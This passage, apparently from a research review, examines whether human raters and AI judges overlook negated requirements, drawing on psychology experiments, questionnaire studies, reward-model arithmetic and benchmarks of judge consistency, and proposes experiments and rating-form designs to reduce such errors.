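Acquiescence, the tendency to say "yes" or "agree" whatever the question, needs a separate check. After each instruction, researchers could ask in one conversation whether "quince" is allowed and in another whether it is forbidden. A model that said "yes" to both would be acquiescing. The meaning of "yes" is clear in both questions, unlike in "This is not a courts question, correct?" Asking the model to name the fruit avoids the problem, because it has nothing to agree with.

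A model that missed the "not" would give the same answers as one drawn to the named word. To tell these apart, researchers could add a neutral remark, such as that "quince" has six letters, and give no instruction about which word to choose. If the model then chose "quince" more often, naming the word would be enough to attract it. The strongest models would probably answer all these short prompts correctly, so researchers would also have to place the instructions among many others in long prompts, where a model could more easily lose track of a "not".

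## Whether human raters overlook a negated requirement

Developers train many models on raters' judgments, typically of which of two answers to an instruction is better. No published study seems to have tested directly whether raters show matching bias when the instruction contains a "not". Experiments on related tasks suggest that raters will misjudge some negated requirements, though a short, clear ban should cause few errors if they have time to read it.

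### Why a forbidden topic might look relevant

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the instruction "Describe this phone for our website, but do not mention prices". One answer covers the screen and the battery. The other covers the same points and adds that the phone costs £400. Prices are one of the few things the instruction mentions, so the second answer has more in common with its wording. A rater who judged by resemblance might think it was more complete or closer to what the writer wanted.

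Evans's account of matching doesn't clearly predict this mistake. In the four-card task, people check the cards that seem relevant, and under "if A then not 3" the 3 is a card they should check. They choose the right cards far more often under that rule than under "if A then 3". By analogy, a rater who is drawn to anything about prices will look at the sentence that breaks the ban, and should find it easier to notice a forbidden price than to notice that a required price is missing. Matching would mislead raters only if they mistook relevance for quality, or forgot the "not" before they judged the answers.

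There are other reasons to doubt that raters would make this mistake. Raters can see the price, whereas a card hides half of its information. People also do much better with rules about what someone must or may do than with abstract ones, and raters can usually take their time.

But people don't always read, even when they have time. *I know what you're going to ask me* (2019) reports an eye-tracking study where people spent as little as 32% of the time they needed to read a survey's instructions, questions and answer options. Their attention also declined as the survey went on. Raters may be more careful, especially if someone checks their work, but they have much more to read.

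### Checking a sentence against a picture

Checking an answer against a ban, as a rater does, is similar to a task that Herbert Clark and William Chase published in 1972. People saw a sentence such as "The star is not above the cross" with a picture of the two symbols, and said whether the sentence was true. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Negative Sentences*, describe two ways of doing this. In the two-step procedure, people check whether the star is above the cross and then reverse the answer. In the one-step procedure, they work out that the cross must be above the star and look for that.

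Response times help to distinguish the procedures. People are slower to reject a false affirmative sentence than to accept a true one. If they judge a negative sentence by first checking its affirmative version, a true negative sentence should take longer than a false one, because its affirmative version is false. In many experiments it does. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* gives the example of "Zebras are not dotted", which is true but at least as hard to process as the false "Zebras are not stripy".

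A rater using the two-step procedure would look for a price and then reverse the result, so that finding one counts against the answer. A rater who forgot to reverse the result would see the price and still reach the wrong verdict. A rater could make this mistake without being drawn to the named topic.

Wang and colleagues measured how often people make errors in such a task. In their main experiment, people read a question such as "Is the apple peeled?" or "Which one isn't peeled?", then saw a short reply beside a picture of two pieces of fruit. They had to judge as quickly and accurately as possible whether the reply was true. They were wrong 4% of the time with affirmative statements and 12% of the time with negative ones. These figures leave out seven of the 64 participants, who got less than 80% right overall, so the error rates for the whole group would be higher.

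In a companion experiment without the questions, people made more errors on true negative sentences than on false ones. A rater with the same tendency would wrongly reject an answer that obeyed a ban more often than they would wrongly accept one that broke it. Either mistake would favour the wrong answer in a comparison.

Extra time to process a negative sentence can remove the delay in judging it. Wang and colleagues describe a Hebrew version of the task in which people saw the sentence five seconds before the picture and judged negative sentences as quickly as affirmative ones. In another study, people read each sentence at their own pace before the picture appeared. Those who spent longer on the negative sentences then judged them as quickly as affirmative ones, while those who read them quickly were slower at the picture and seemed to use the two-step procedure. A rater who stops to work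 out what a ban allows should therefore find the answers easier to judge.

### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Questionnaires provide evidence from a setting closer to a rater's work, since people read many short texts and judge each one. Designers often include reversed items, which express the opposite of the others. A pupil who agrees with "I usually do well in mathematics" should disagree with "Mathematics is harder for me than for many of my classmates". Some people agree with both or disagree with both.

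Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, found that people misresponded to reversed items about 20% of the time on average, across four experiments and an analysis of published data. The pattern fitted an explanation much like the one for the picture task, in which errors and response times increase with the number of mental steps needed to compare a statement with one's own belief. The researchers could not attribute the pattern to inattention or acquiescence.

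Many reversed items don't contain a "not", so the 20% figure doesn't estimate how often raters would miss one. *Reversed Item Bias* (Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, 2013) used only opposites, such as "pleased with myself" and "annoyed with myself". It tested 306 people in the UK on self-esteem and 595 in the US on optimism. Inconsistent answering accounted for about 9% of the variation in answers in the first study and 8% in the second. Some people who answered inconsistently may have meant what they said, since someone can be neither pleased nor annoyed with themselves. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* makes the general point that answers can look inconsistent in a statistical model without being logically inconsistent.

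*Misresponse to survey questions* (Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, 2018) separated the effect of "not" from the effect of using an opposite. Its design resembles the negations paradigm and uses items such as "talkative", "not talkative", "quiet" and "not quiet". An extravert who overlooked every "not" would agree with "not talkative" and disagree with "not quiet". Baumgartner's slides of the same title show how closely answers to each item tracked extraversion, with higher numbers meaning a closer link.

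| Item | Link with extraversion |
|---|---|
| Talkative | 1.17 |
| Not talkative | 0.75 |
| Quiet | 0.36 |
| Not quiet | 0.45 |

Adding "not" weakened the link by 0.17 on average, but the uncertainty interval ran from a fall of 0.58 to a rise of 0.24, so there may have been no effect. Using "quiet" instead of "talkative" weakened it by 0.55, with an interval that excluded zero. This difference may arise partly because a quiet person isn't necessarily an introvert. The result gives little support for the idea that people often overlook "not" in a short item, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

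Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is carelessness. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (Steinmann, 2024), a review for questionnaire designers, reports that studies have flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents as inconsistent. In one study of fourth-graders, the share was 2% in Sweden and 36% in Honduras. Fourth-graders were inconsistent more often than eighth-graders, which suggests a lack of reading skill, because younger children are probably no less diligent. In Baumgartner and colleagues' eye-tracking study, some people looked longer at negative items and still answered inconsistently. Low conscientiousness also predicted inconsistency in one study, but less strongly than poor reading comprehension did. If the same holds for raters, telling them to pay attention won't be enough when the wording is hard to follow.

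### Sentences that most readers take the wrong way round

People make their worst errors on sentences with several negatives. In 1979, Wason and Shuli Reich drew attention to the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". It means that we should ignore all head injuries, however trivial, just as "No missile is too small to be banned" means that we should ban all missiles, however small. Most people think the head injury sentence means that we should never ignore a head injury. Fewer than 10% of the people Wason and Reich tested understood it correctly.

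*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) found the same problem with 40 sets of such sentences. Each person saw one sentence and answered one question, such as "Can you ignore head injuries?" Only 28% of answers were correct, compared with 83% for GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. The test was hard for people because the words appeared one at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and answers that took more than five seconds scored zero, whereas a rater can reread the sentence. Still, guessing would get about half of the answers right, so a score of 28% suggests that many people understood the opposite of what the sentence said, unless a large share ran out of time.

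In four experiments, Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (*A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, 2023) found that people misread such a sentence more often when the meaning they expected was more plausible, and also when a small slip in the wording could have turned a sensible sentence into the one on the page. This suggests that readers treat an odd sentence as a slightly garbled version of a sensible one and repair it without noticing.

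"Do not mention prices" has one negative and a plausible purpose, so it should be much safer than "Do not omit any warning unless it is not relevant", or than a ban that seems to defeat the purpose of the task. If a company tells its support assistant not to explain how to reset a password, a rater may well prefer the answer that explains it. The recorded preference would be the same whether the rater misread the ban or understood it and decided that the user needed help.

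### How far raters agree about requirements

Several recent benchmarks include checks on how well people can judge whether a model has met a requirement. *ANCHOR* (2026) covers coding agents, and *VCIFBench* (2026) covers questions about videos. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) cover written answers to instructions with several requirements. The table shows how far the raters agreed. Kappa measures agreement, allowing for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

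| Benchmark | Raters for each item | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ANCHOR* | 5 | 480 judgments | kappa .83 |
| *VCIFBench* | 3 | 630 judgments | kappa .93 |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 | a tenth of 141 instructions | kappa .88 |
| Wen and colleagues | 2 | 6,011 answers | kappa .67 at first, .87 on review |
| *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* | 2 | 250 answers | agreement score .94 |

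Raters who all missed the same "not" would still agree, so high agreement doesn't prove accuracy. But it does limit how often they could have missed one independently. In the *VCIFBench* check, all three raters gave the same verdict on 96% of 630 judgments, which leaves about 24 disagreements. If each rater had a separate 20% chance of misjudging a ban, they would disagree on 48% of bans. Even if bans caused all 24 disagreements, that error rate could apply to only about 50 judgments. These raters had training and a codebook with examples for every type of requirement, so other raters may do worse.

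Wen and colleagues also compared people's judgments with carefully reviewed labels, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. People scored .92 at identifying requirements that an answer had followed and .74 at identifying those it had violated. Most of this gap is probably due to the rarity of violations rather than a tendency to overlook them. Only about a quarter of the requirements were violated, and F1 is lower for rarer cases even when the error rate is the same. Someone who misjudged 11% of each kind would score roughly .92 and .80.

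One result suggests that human raters don't reward answers just for echoing the instruction. Coding agents sometimes acknowledge a requirement in their final report without acting on it. In *ANCHOR*, human evaluators consistently marked these cases as failures, while the AI judge was somewhat more lenient.

These benchmarks don't settle whether raters overlook negation, because they don't separate negated requirements from positive ones. Lee and colleagues sort requirements into eight types, including format, style and numbers, and Wen and colleagues use seven. A ban on a word falls into the same type as a requirement to use one. To measure the effect of "not", researchers would have to label the bans separately and compare them with positive requirements that are equally easy to check.

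### How a missed "not" would enter training

Developers often use raters' choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In the usual formula, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score)).

If a share p of raters prefers the first answer, the reward model should learn a margin equal to the log-odds of that preference, ln(p / (1 − p)).

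Suppose two answers differ only in that one obeys a ban on prices and the other breaks it. If 99% of raters prefer the answer that obeys, the margin in log-odds is ln(99), or about 4.6. If 20% miss the "not" and prefer the answer that breaks the ban, the margin falls to ln(4), or about 1.4. These percentages are hypothetical.

The answer that obeys the ban still scores higher, so the model would still learn to follow the ban if nothing else differed. The smaller margin matters when the reward model favours the forbidden answer for another reason. Suppose the answer with prices is also more detailed, and the reward model adds 2 points for detail. With a margin of 4.6, the answer that obeys the ban would still score 2.6 points higher, but with a margin of 1.4 it would score 0.6 points lower, and training would push the model towards breaking the ban.

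Adding raters helps if they make mistakes independently. With three raters who each have a 20% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and with five, about 6% of the time. But if a sentence misleads most readers, as the one about head injuries does, the majority will be wrong however many raters there are.

The problem could be worse if bans are as uncommon in the training data as they are in developers' prompts. A reward model could then do well on most comparisons by favouring answers that cover whatever the instruction mentions. It would have to learn the exception from the few comparisons that involve bans, and errors in those comparisons would make that exception harder to learn. Raters who merely forgot a "not" could therefore train a model to favour any topic an instruction mentions, even a banned one.

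### An experiment with raters

To find out whether raters make this mistake, researchers could write pairs of short phone descriptions that are equally good, one mentioning the price and the other the camera. Each rater would see many pairs for different products, each pair with only one of four instructions: "Mention the price", "Do not mention the price", "Mention the camera" or "Do not mention the camera".

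The matching index works as it does for the cards, except that the answer on the named topic replaces the named card. If raters were wrong 1% of the time on the positive instructions and 20% on the bans, the index would be .19.

After some of the choices, the rater would answer a question on a new screen about what the instruction had said on the topic. The answers would help separate three causes of error.

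| Cause | Instructions that produce errors | What the rater remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the "not" | Both bans | A request to mention the topic |
| Being drawn to the named topic | Both bans | A ban on the topic |
| Preferring answers with prices | "Do not mention the price" and "Mention the camera" | The correct instruction |

Raters' memory of the instruction isn't perfectly reliable, because they might reconstruct it to justify their choice, as people seem to do when they explain their choice of cards. As a check, eye-tracking would show whether they had looked at the "not" and at the sentence that violated the instruction.

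Raters who found a ban confusing might also guess. A version with three answers could detect this. The instruction would be "Write about the battery, not the price", with one answer each about the battery, the price and the camera. Raters who guessed would choose the price and camera answers about equally often, while raters drawn to the named topic would choose the price answer more often. Half of the raters would get "not the camera" instead, in case one of the wrong answers was more appealing.

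The number of judgments needed depends on the size of the effect. An increase in errors from 1% to 20% would probably show up with about 40 independent judgments of each kind. Researchers would need about 590 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 2% to 5%. These numbers would be higher if each rater made several judgments, because judgments from the same rater aren't fully independent. The experiment should also vary the time allowed and the number of other requirements, since a ban that is obvious on its own might be easy to miss as the ninth item in a list.

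### Rating forms that reduce the risk

A form can be worded so that raters don't have to reverse their answer. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model had to write two sentences without the letter "e", and the question was "Does the generated text avoid using the letter 'e'?" A rater who finds an "e" has to answer "no". If the question were "Does the text contain the letter 'e'?", the rater could report what they saw, and software could count "yes" as a violation. This wording follows Steinmann's advice to use only positively worded items, especially for people with weaker reading skills.

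Positive questions don't prevent acquiescence, the tendency to answer "yes" regardless of content. Weijters and Baumgartner's *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys* recommends keeping some reversed items in questionnaires, with caution, partly because they help control for acquiescence. A simpler option for rating forms is to ask anyone who answers "yes" to highlight the forbidden passage. That would not catch a careless "no", so developers should also include some responses with known violations.

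The timing and order of the questions may matter too. Based on the Hebrew picture experiment, it may help to show raters the instruction a few seconds before the answers. A single ban probably shouldn't come at the end of a long list of positive requirements. In the self-esteem study by Weijters and colleagues, reversed items either followed a block of regular ones or were spread through the questionnaire. Inconsistent answering that a general tendency to agree didn't explain varied almost four times as much in the first arrangement. The optimism study didn't confirm that order affects carelessness, so the evidence on order is mixed.

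Grouping all the bans under a heading such as "Must not contain" might help raters. In an experiment in *How Not to Fall for the White Bear*, negation slowed people's responses by 59 milliseconds when their previous response was ordinary, but by only 21 milliseconds when it was negated. A crossed-out symbol beside each ban might also help. When an experiment in *Can We Prepare to Negate?* used pictures instead of words, negation still slowed people down but did not increase their errors. Both experiments involved fast, simple responses, so these ideas need testing on real rating tasks.

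Raters should check each requirement before they give an overall preference, so that a fluent or detailed answer doesn't distract them from a violation. Separate checks take longer, but developers could limit them to requirements that forbid something and let raters judge everything else in one comparison.

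## Whether AI judges keep their verdict when the question is negated

AI judges now do much of the rating that people once did. The larger ones usually reach the same verdict when the question is negated, but even the best occasionally give contradictory answers, and small models often do. These contradictions are poor evidence of matching bias, though, because a judge biased toward whatever the question names could still give consistent answers.

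Researchers usually test this consistency with polarity pairs. They ask a judge "Is this text toxic?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is this text non-toxic?" If the judge gives the same answer to both, it has contradicted itself. Researchers can run the test without knowing whether the text really is toxic. The test also gives a minimum error rate. One answer in every contradictory pair must be wrong, so a judge that contradicts itself on 20% of texts gets at least 10% of its answers wrong. The true error rate may be much higher, because the test can't detect cases where the judge gets both answers wrong.

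### Why matching needs a different test

Suppose a judge gets four questions about a true answer. The table shows how an accurate judge and three judges, each with a different fault, would reply.

| Judge | Is it true? | Is it not true? | Is it false? | Is it not false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | yes | no | no | yes |
| Acquiesces | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Misses the "not" | yes | yes | no | no |
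| Drawn to the named property | yes | no | yes | no |

The judge in the last row decides that the answer is true when the question mentions truth, and false when it mentions falsity. It gives opposite replies to "Is it true?" and "Is it not true?". An accurate judge does the same, so a pair of questions made with "not" can't reveal the error. The judge says "yes" to both "Is it true?" and "Is it false?", so with that pair it appears to acquiesce.

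Asking all four questions distinguishes the faults, because the questions vary the named property and the negation separately, as the negations paradigm does. Kim and colleagues' benchmark, *FramingQA*, also has plain and negated questions that name the same option, but a "no" to its negated questions can mean two things.

### Contradictions among 14 judges

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI judges polarity pairs for four tasks. The judges decided whether 1,000 answers were truthful, whether 300 responses gave usable guidance towards a prohibited goal, whether 1,000 comments were toxic and whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical. They wrote a one-sentence rationale before each "yes" or "no". The table shows the percentage of contradictions for nine of the judges. Each column is headed by the key word of the negated question.

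| Judge | "not truthful" | "avoid" guidance | "non-toxic" | "incorrect" grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
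| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |

A judge that answered at random would contradict itself half the time, so the two smallest models in the table did worse than chance. Larger models generally did better, but not on every task. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity pairs, compared with 6% for the 7B version. A judge that handles one question well may fail on another.

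Hwang and colleagues also measured whether each judge leaned toward "yes" or "no". A consistent judge says "yes" to exactly half the questions, because it says "yes" to one question in each pair. The Llama models said "yes" slightly more than half the time and the OpenAI models slightly less, while the Qwen models varied. Most of these leans were under 3 percentage points, but they are large relative to the number of contradictions. The published figures imply that Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" to both questions in about 6.6% of all pairs and "no" to both in 1.8%. For GPT-5, the shares were about 1.0% and 3.7%.

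A judge with a lean near zero can still contradict itself often. Llama 3.2 1B leaned by only 0.2 points because it answered "yes" to both questions about as often as it answered "no" to both, in roughly 32% of pairs each. Guessing could produce this balance, and so could missing the negation, which leads to "yes" twice when the text has the property and "no" twice when it doesn't.

Only the truthfulness question contains the word "not". The four OpenAI models gave contradictory answers on about 7% of the truthfulness pairs, compared with 10% for "avoid", 4% for "non-toxic" and 6% for "incorrect". The tasks differ in difficulty as well as wording, so these figures don't show whether "not" is harder than the alternatives. The wording also affects what a contradiction could mean. "Correct" and "incorrect" name opposite properties, so a judge that favors the named property would answer "yes"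 to both. "Non-toxic" still mentions toxicity, so that judge would be consistent.

"Avoid" isn't quite the negation of "provide". In one example, GPT-5 answered "no" when asked whether a response about stealing from a charity provided usable guidance, because the response was too vague. It also answered "no" when asked whether the response avoided such guidance, because setting up a fake charity was a specific tactic. The response was probably a borderline case, and GPT-5 seems to have required clear evidence to answer "yes" to either question. This is still a problem for anyone relying on the verdict, but it isn't a failure to notice the negation.

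Random variation explains little of the result. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical questions, its verdicts disagreed in 0.8% of cases, compared with 5.7% for the polarity pairs. But any rewording might have changed some verdicts. In an example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), DeepSeek answered "safe" in three identical runs, but "unsafe" after the researchers replaced some words in the safety policy with synonyms. Lee and colleagues found that reordering or reformatting a judge's prompt changed 3% to 11% of verdicts, depending on the model. Their judges chose among three labels instead of two, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that negation may not be especially disruptive for the best judges. A fair test would also include a question reworded without adding a negation.

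### Whether models tend to say "yes"

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a question whatever it asks, affects people's survey answers by about 10%, according to an estimate cited in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Braun tested five models on questions about legal texts, 3,394 of them in English. One version offered a neutral choice, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void". Others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English the models leaned towards "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

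The published counts don't support that conclusion. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option, such as "void", in the neutral version. This works for "Do you agree?", but a "no" to "Do you disagree?" means that the clause is valid. Pairing the two questions avoids the problem, because a consistent model would say "yes" to one question in each pair, or half of them in total. Here are the English results calculated this way.

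| Model | "Yes" to "agree", % | "Yes" to "disagree", % | "Yes" overall, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 59 | 63 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42 | 78 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 53 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 92 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 57 | 49 |

Four of the five models leaned towards "yes", as people do, and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. Hwang and colleagues found a lean in the same direction for Llama and GPT-4o. The leans are much larger here, perhaps because the models had to answer in one word without giving reasons, though the tasks also differ.

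### "They should" and "they should not"

Some judgments have no answer key, so a test can measure little besides their consistency. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, but he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", then give their reasons. Each model responded 30 times to each of these versions and to each of two longer wordings for every dilemma, which produced about 27,000 decisions.

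Elkins and Chun count a model as endorsing an action if it agrees that the action "should" be done or disagrees that it "should not". By this measure, four small open models endorsed the actions 24% of the time when the proposal was affirmative and 77% when it was negated. The models therefore agreed with the two wordings at nearly the same rate, 24% for "should" and about 23% for "should not".

| Models | Agreed with "should", % | Agreed with "should not", % |
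|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24 | 23 |
| Eight US commercial models | 25 | 66 |
| Four Chinese models | 37 | 79 |

If a model always took a side and was consistent, its two percentages would add up to 100. The small models mostly disagreed with both proposals, which is the opposite of acquiescence.

Someone can disagree with a prohibition without endorsing the action. They might reject "He should not rob the store" because they think robbery is permissible but not required, or that the case is too uncertain for a "should". Elkins and Chun therefore treat their measure as an upper limit on endorsement.

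Elkins and Chun also describe the small models as blind to negation. The nearly equal rates of 24% and 23% fit that description, but a habit of answering "disagree" would produce them too, and results for individual dilemmas count against blindness. In the robbery dilemma, the small models agreed with "should" 52% of the time and never agreed with "should not". In another dilemma, a soldier is ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that the soldier should not, which is perfectly consistent. Elkins and Chun say the models ignored the "not", but a model that did so would have agreed with both proposals.

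### What human coders found in the answers

Two people read 198 of the responses, including the reasons, and recorded whether each one supported the action, opposed it, called it permissible but not required, was uncertain or refused to judge. The binary measure had counted 102 of these responses as endorsements, but the coders judged that 39 of them (38%) were not. Only one of the 39 called the action permissible but not required, so that category explains little of the overcount. In 25 of the 39, the model gave reasons against the action it had been counted as endorsing.

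The overcount was 38% overall, but it varied with the wording. None of the nine endorsements of plain "should" proposals was an overcount. More than half of the 102 came from a longer wording, such as "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", where the overcount was 46%.

The coding greatly reduces the apparent effect of negation. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that, across all models, 34% of responses to "should" and 26% of responses to "should not" supported the action. For negated proposals, including the longer ones, the share was between 32% and 36% in each of the three groups. The small models' 77% therefore results mostly from the measure. Still, someone who used only the "agree" or "disagree" would get an answer that depended on the wording.

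In 13% of the coded responses, the reasons contradicted the verdict. The share was 32% for the small open models and under 5% for each of the other groups. The format probably contributed, since a model that had already written "disagree" could not change its verdict after working through the case. In a companion audit of 23 models, *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) told the models to think through the ethical considerations first. Small open models still varied about 2.2 times as much as commercial ones, although that audit uses the same binary measure and also includes the longer wordings. Training a model to reason may help more than asking it to think. In the 16-model study, the largest swing across all four wordings averaged 47 percentage points for the ordinary version of Grok 4.1 and 20 for its reasoning version.

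Elkins and Chun also tested whether an AI judge could code the responses. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human coders on 81% of them and recognised support and opposition well. But it failed completely on the other three categories, and its average score across all five was .35, half the .70 they required. GPT-5-mini used only two of the five categories. An audit that relied on either judge would record a firm opinion where the audited model had expressed doubt or refused to answer.

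Their conclusion that AI judges can't replace human coders is broader than this evidence supports. The test used two older AI judges, and one of the five categories contained a single response but counted for a fifth of the score. The verdicts of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, closely matched people's on the narrower judgments Yoon and colleagues gave it.

These results don't measure whether models obey instructions. As Elkins and Chun say, their proposals describe what a third person should do, so a model that disagrees with "He should not rob the store" has not broken an instruction.

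### Judges that check single requirements

Two of the benchmarks that also measured agreement between human raters provide closer evidence about instructions. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored .91 at identifying requirements that an answer had followed and .68 at identifying violations, a little below people on both. Llama 3.3 70B scored .85 and .34. It was not far from marking every requirement as followed, which would score about .85 and 0 because only about a quarter of the requirements were violated.

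The judges tested by Lee and colleagues had a similar weakness. Their accuracy ranged from 77% to 86%, but a judge that approved everything would have scored 85%, because answers fully met that share of the 653 requirements. The judges were good at recognising met requirements, worse at recognising violations and worst at recognising partial success, which most of them tended to mark as full success.

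Neither benchmark separates bans from requests, so it is unclear whether judges miss a broken ban more often than a neglected request. The design of *SEQUOR* (2026) could settle this. For each of 500 requirements, *SEQUOR* used models to write one answer that satisfied the requirement and one that violated it. Sorting the requirements into bans and requests would allow a comparison of the two, with equal numbers of satisfying and violating answers in each group.

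An AI judge that leans towards "yes" will approve too many texts when asked whether a text avoids a fault, and reject too many when asked whether it contains the fault. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt that requires every criterion to be worded so that meeting it is good. This is simple, but it means that a lean towards "yes" inflates every score.

*LexRubric* (2026) uses both positive and negative criteria. For a negative criterion, "true" means that the answer has a fault and loses points. If a judge leans toward one verdict, this mix raises some scores and lowers others. But the judge might take "true" as praise even when the criterion is negative, so the prompt explains the rule several times.

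### When to ask both ways

Asking both the original question and its negation about every text doubles the number of calls to the judge, but an occasional audit costs little. With 400 texts and a contradiction rate of 6%, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a judge like GPT-5-mini from one like Llama 3.1 8B. Developers should run the audit on the exact question they plan to use, and repeat it when they change the model or the prompt. They should also include a reworded affirmative question, to see how much of the inconsistency comes from negation rather than from rewording in general.

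Asking the question both ways every time makes sense when a single verdict has serious consequences, such as blocking a response or removing someone's comment. At GPT-5-mini's rate of 3.2% for toxicity, checking 10,000 comments would require 10,000 extra calls and leave about 320 contradictions for a person to review. With Llama 3.1 8B and the jailbreak question, the number to review would be about 4,100, so another judge would be better. The extra calls are harder to justify when the verdicts only feed into an average score for comparing two models, since a constant lean toward one answer will affect both models similarly. Judges that provide training rewards need more care, because missed violations could teach a model to break bans, just as human raters' errors could.

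Repeating a question is a poor substitute for negating it, because a judge that leans towards "yes" will lean that way each time. Repetition can still improve accuracy. Wen and colleagues measured how closely the rankings from GLM-4.6's checks matched human rankings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised the score from .42 to .48. Turning off the model's reasoning lowered it to .28, so developers should make sure reasoning is on before they pay for extra questions.

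When a judge's answers to the affirmative and negated questions contradict each other, a person or a stronger judge should decide. Averaging the two answers is riskier, because Hwang and colleagues report how often the answers conflict but not which wording gives more correct ones. If judges are less accurate on negated questions, averaging could give worse results than using the affirmative question alone. Elkins and Chun also recommend asking both ways and flagging conflicts, though they note that nobody has tested whether this reduces errors in practice.

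An audit for matching bias needs some texts with known answers, and questions that also name the opposite property, such as "Is it false?" and "Is it not false?" A judge that followed the named property would make most of its mistakes when the question named a property the text didn't have, with or without a "not".
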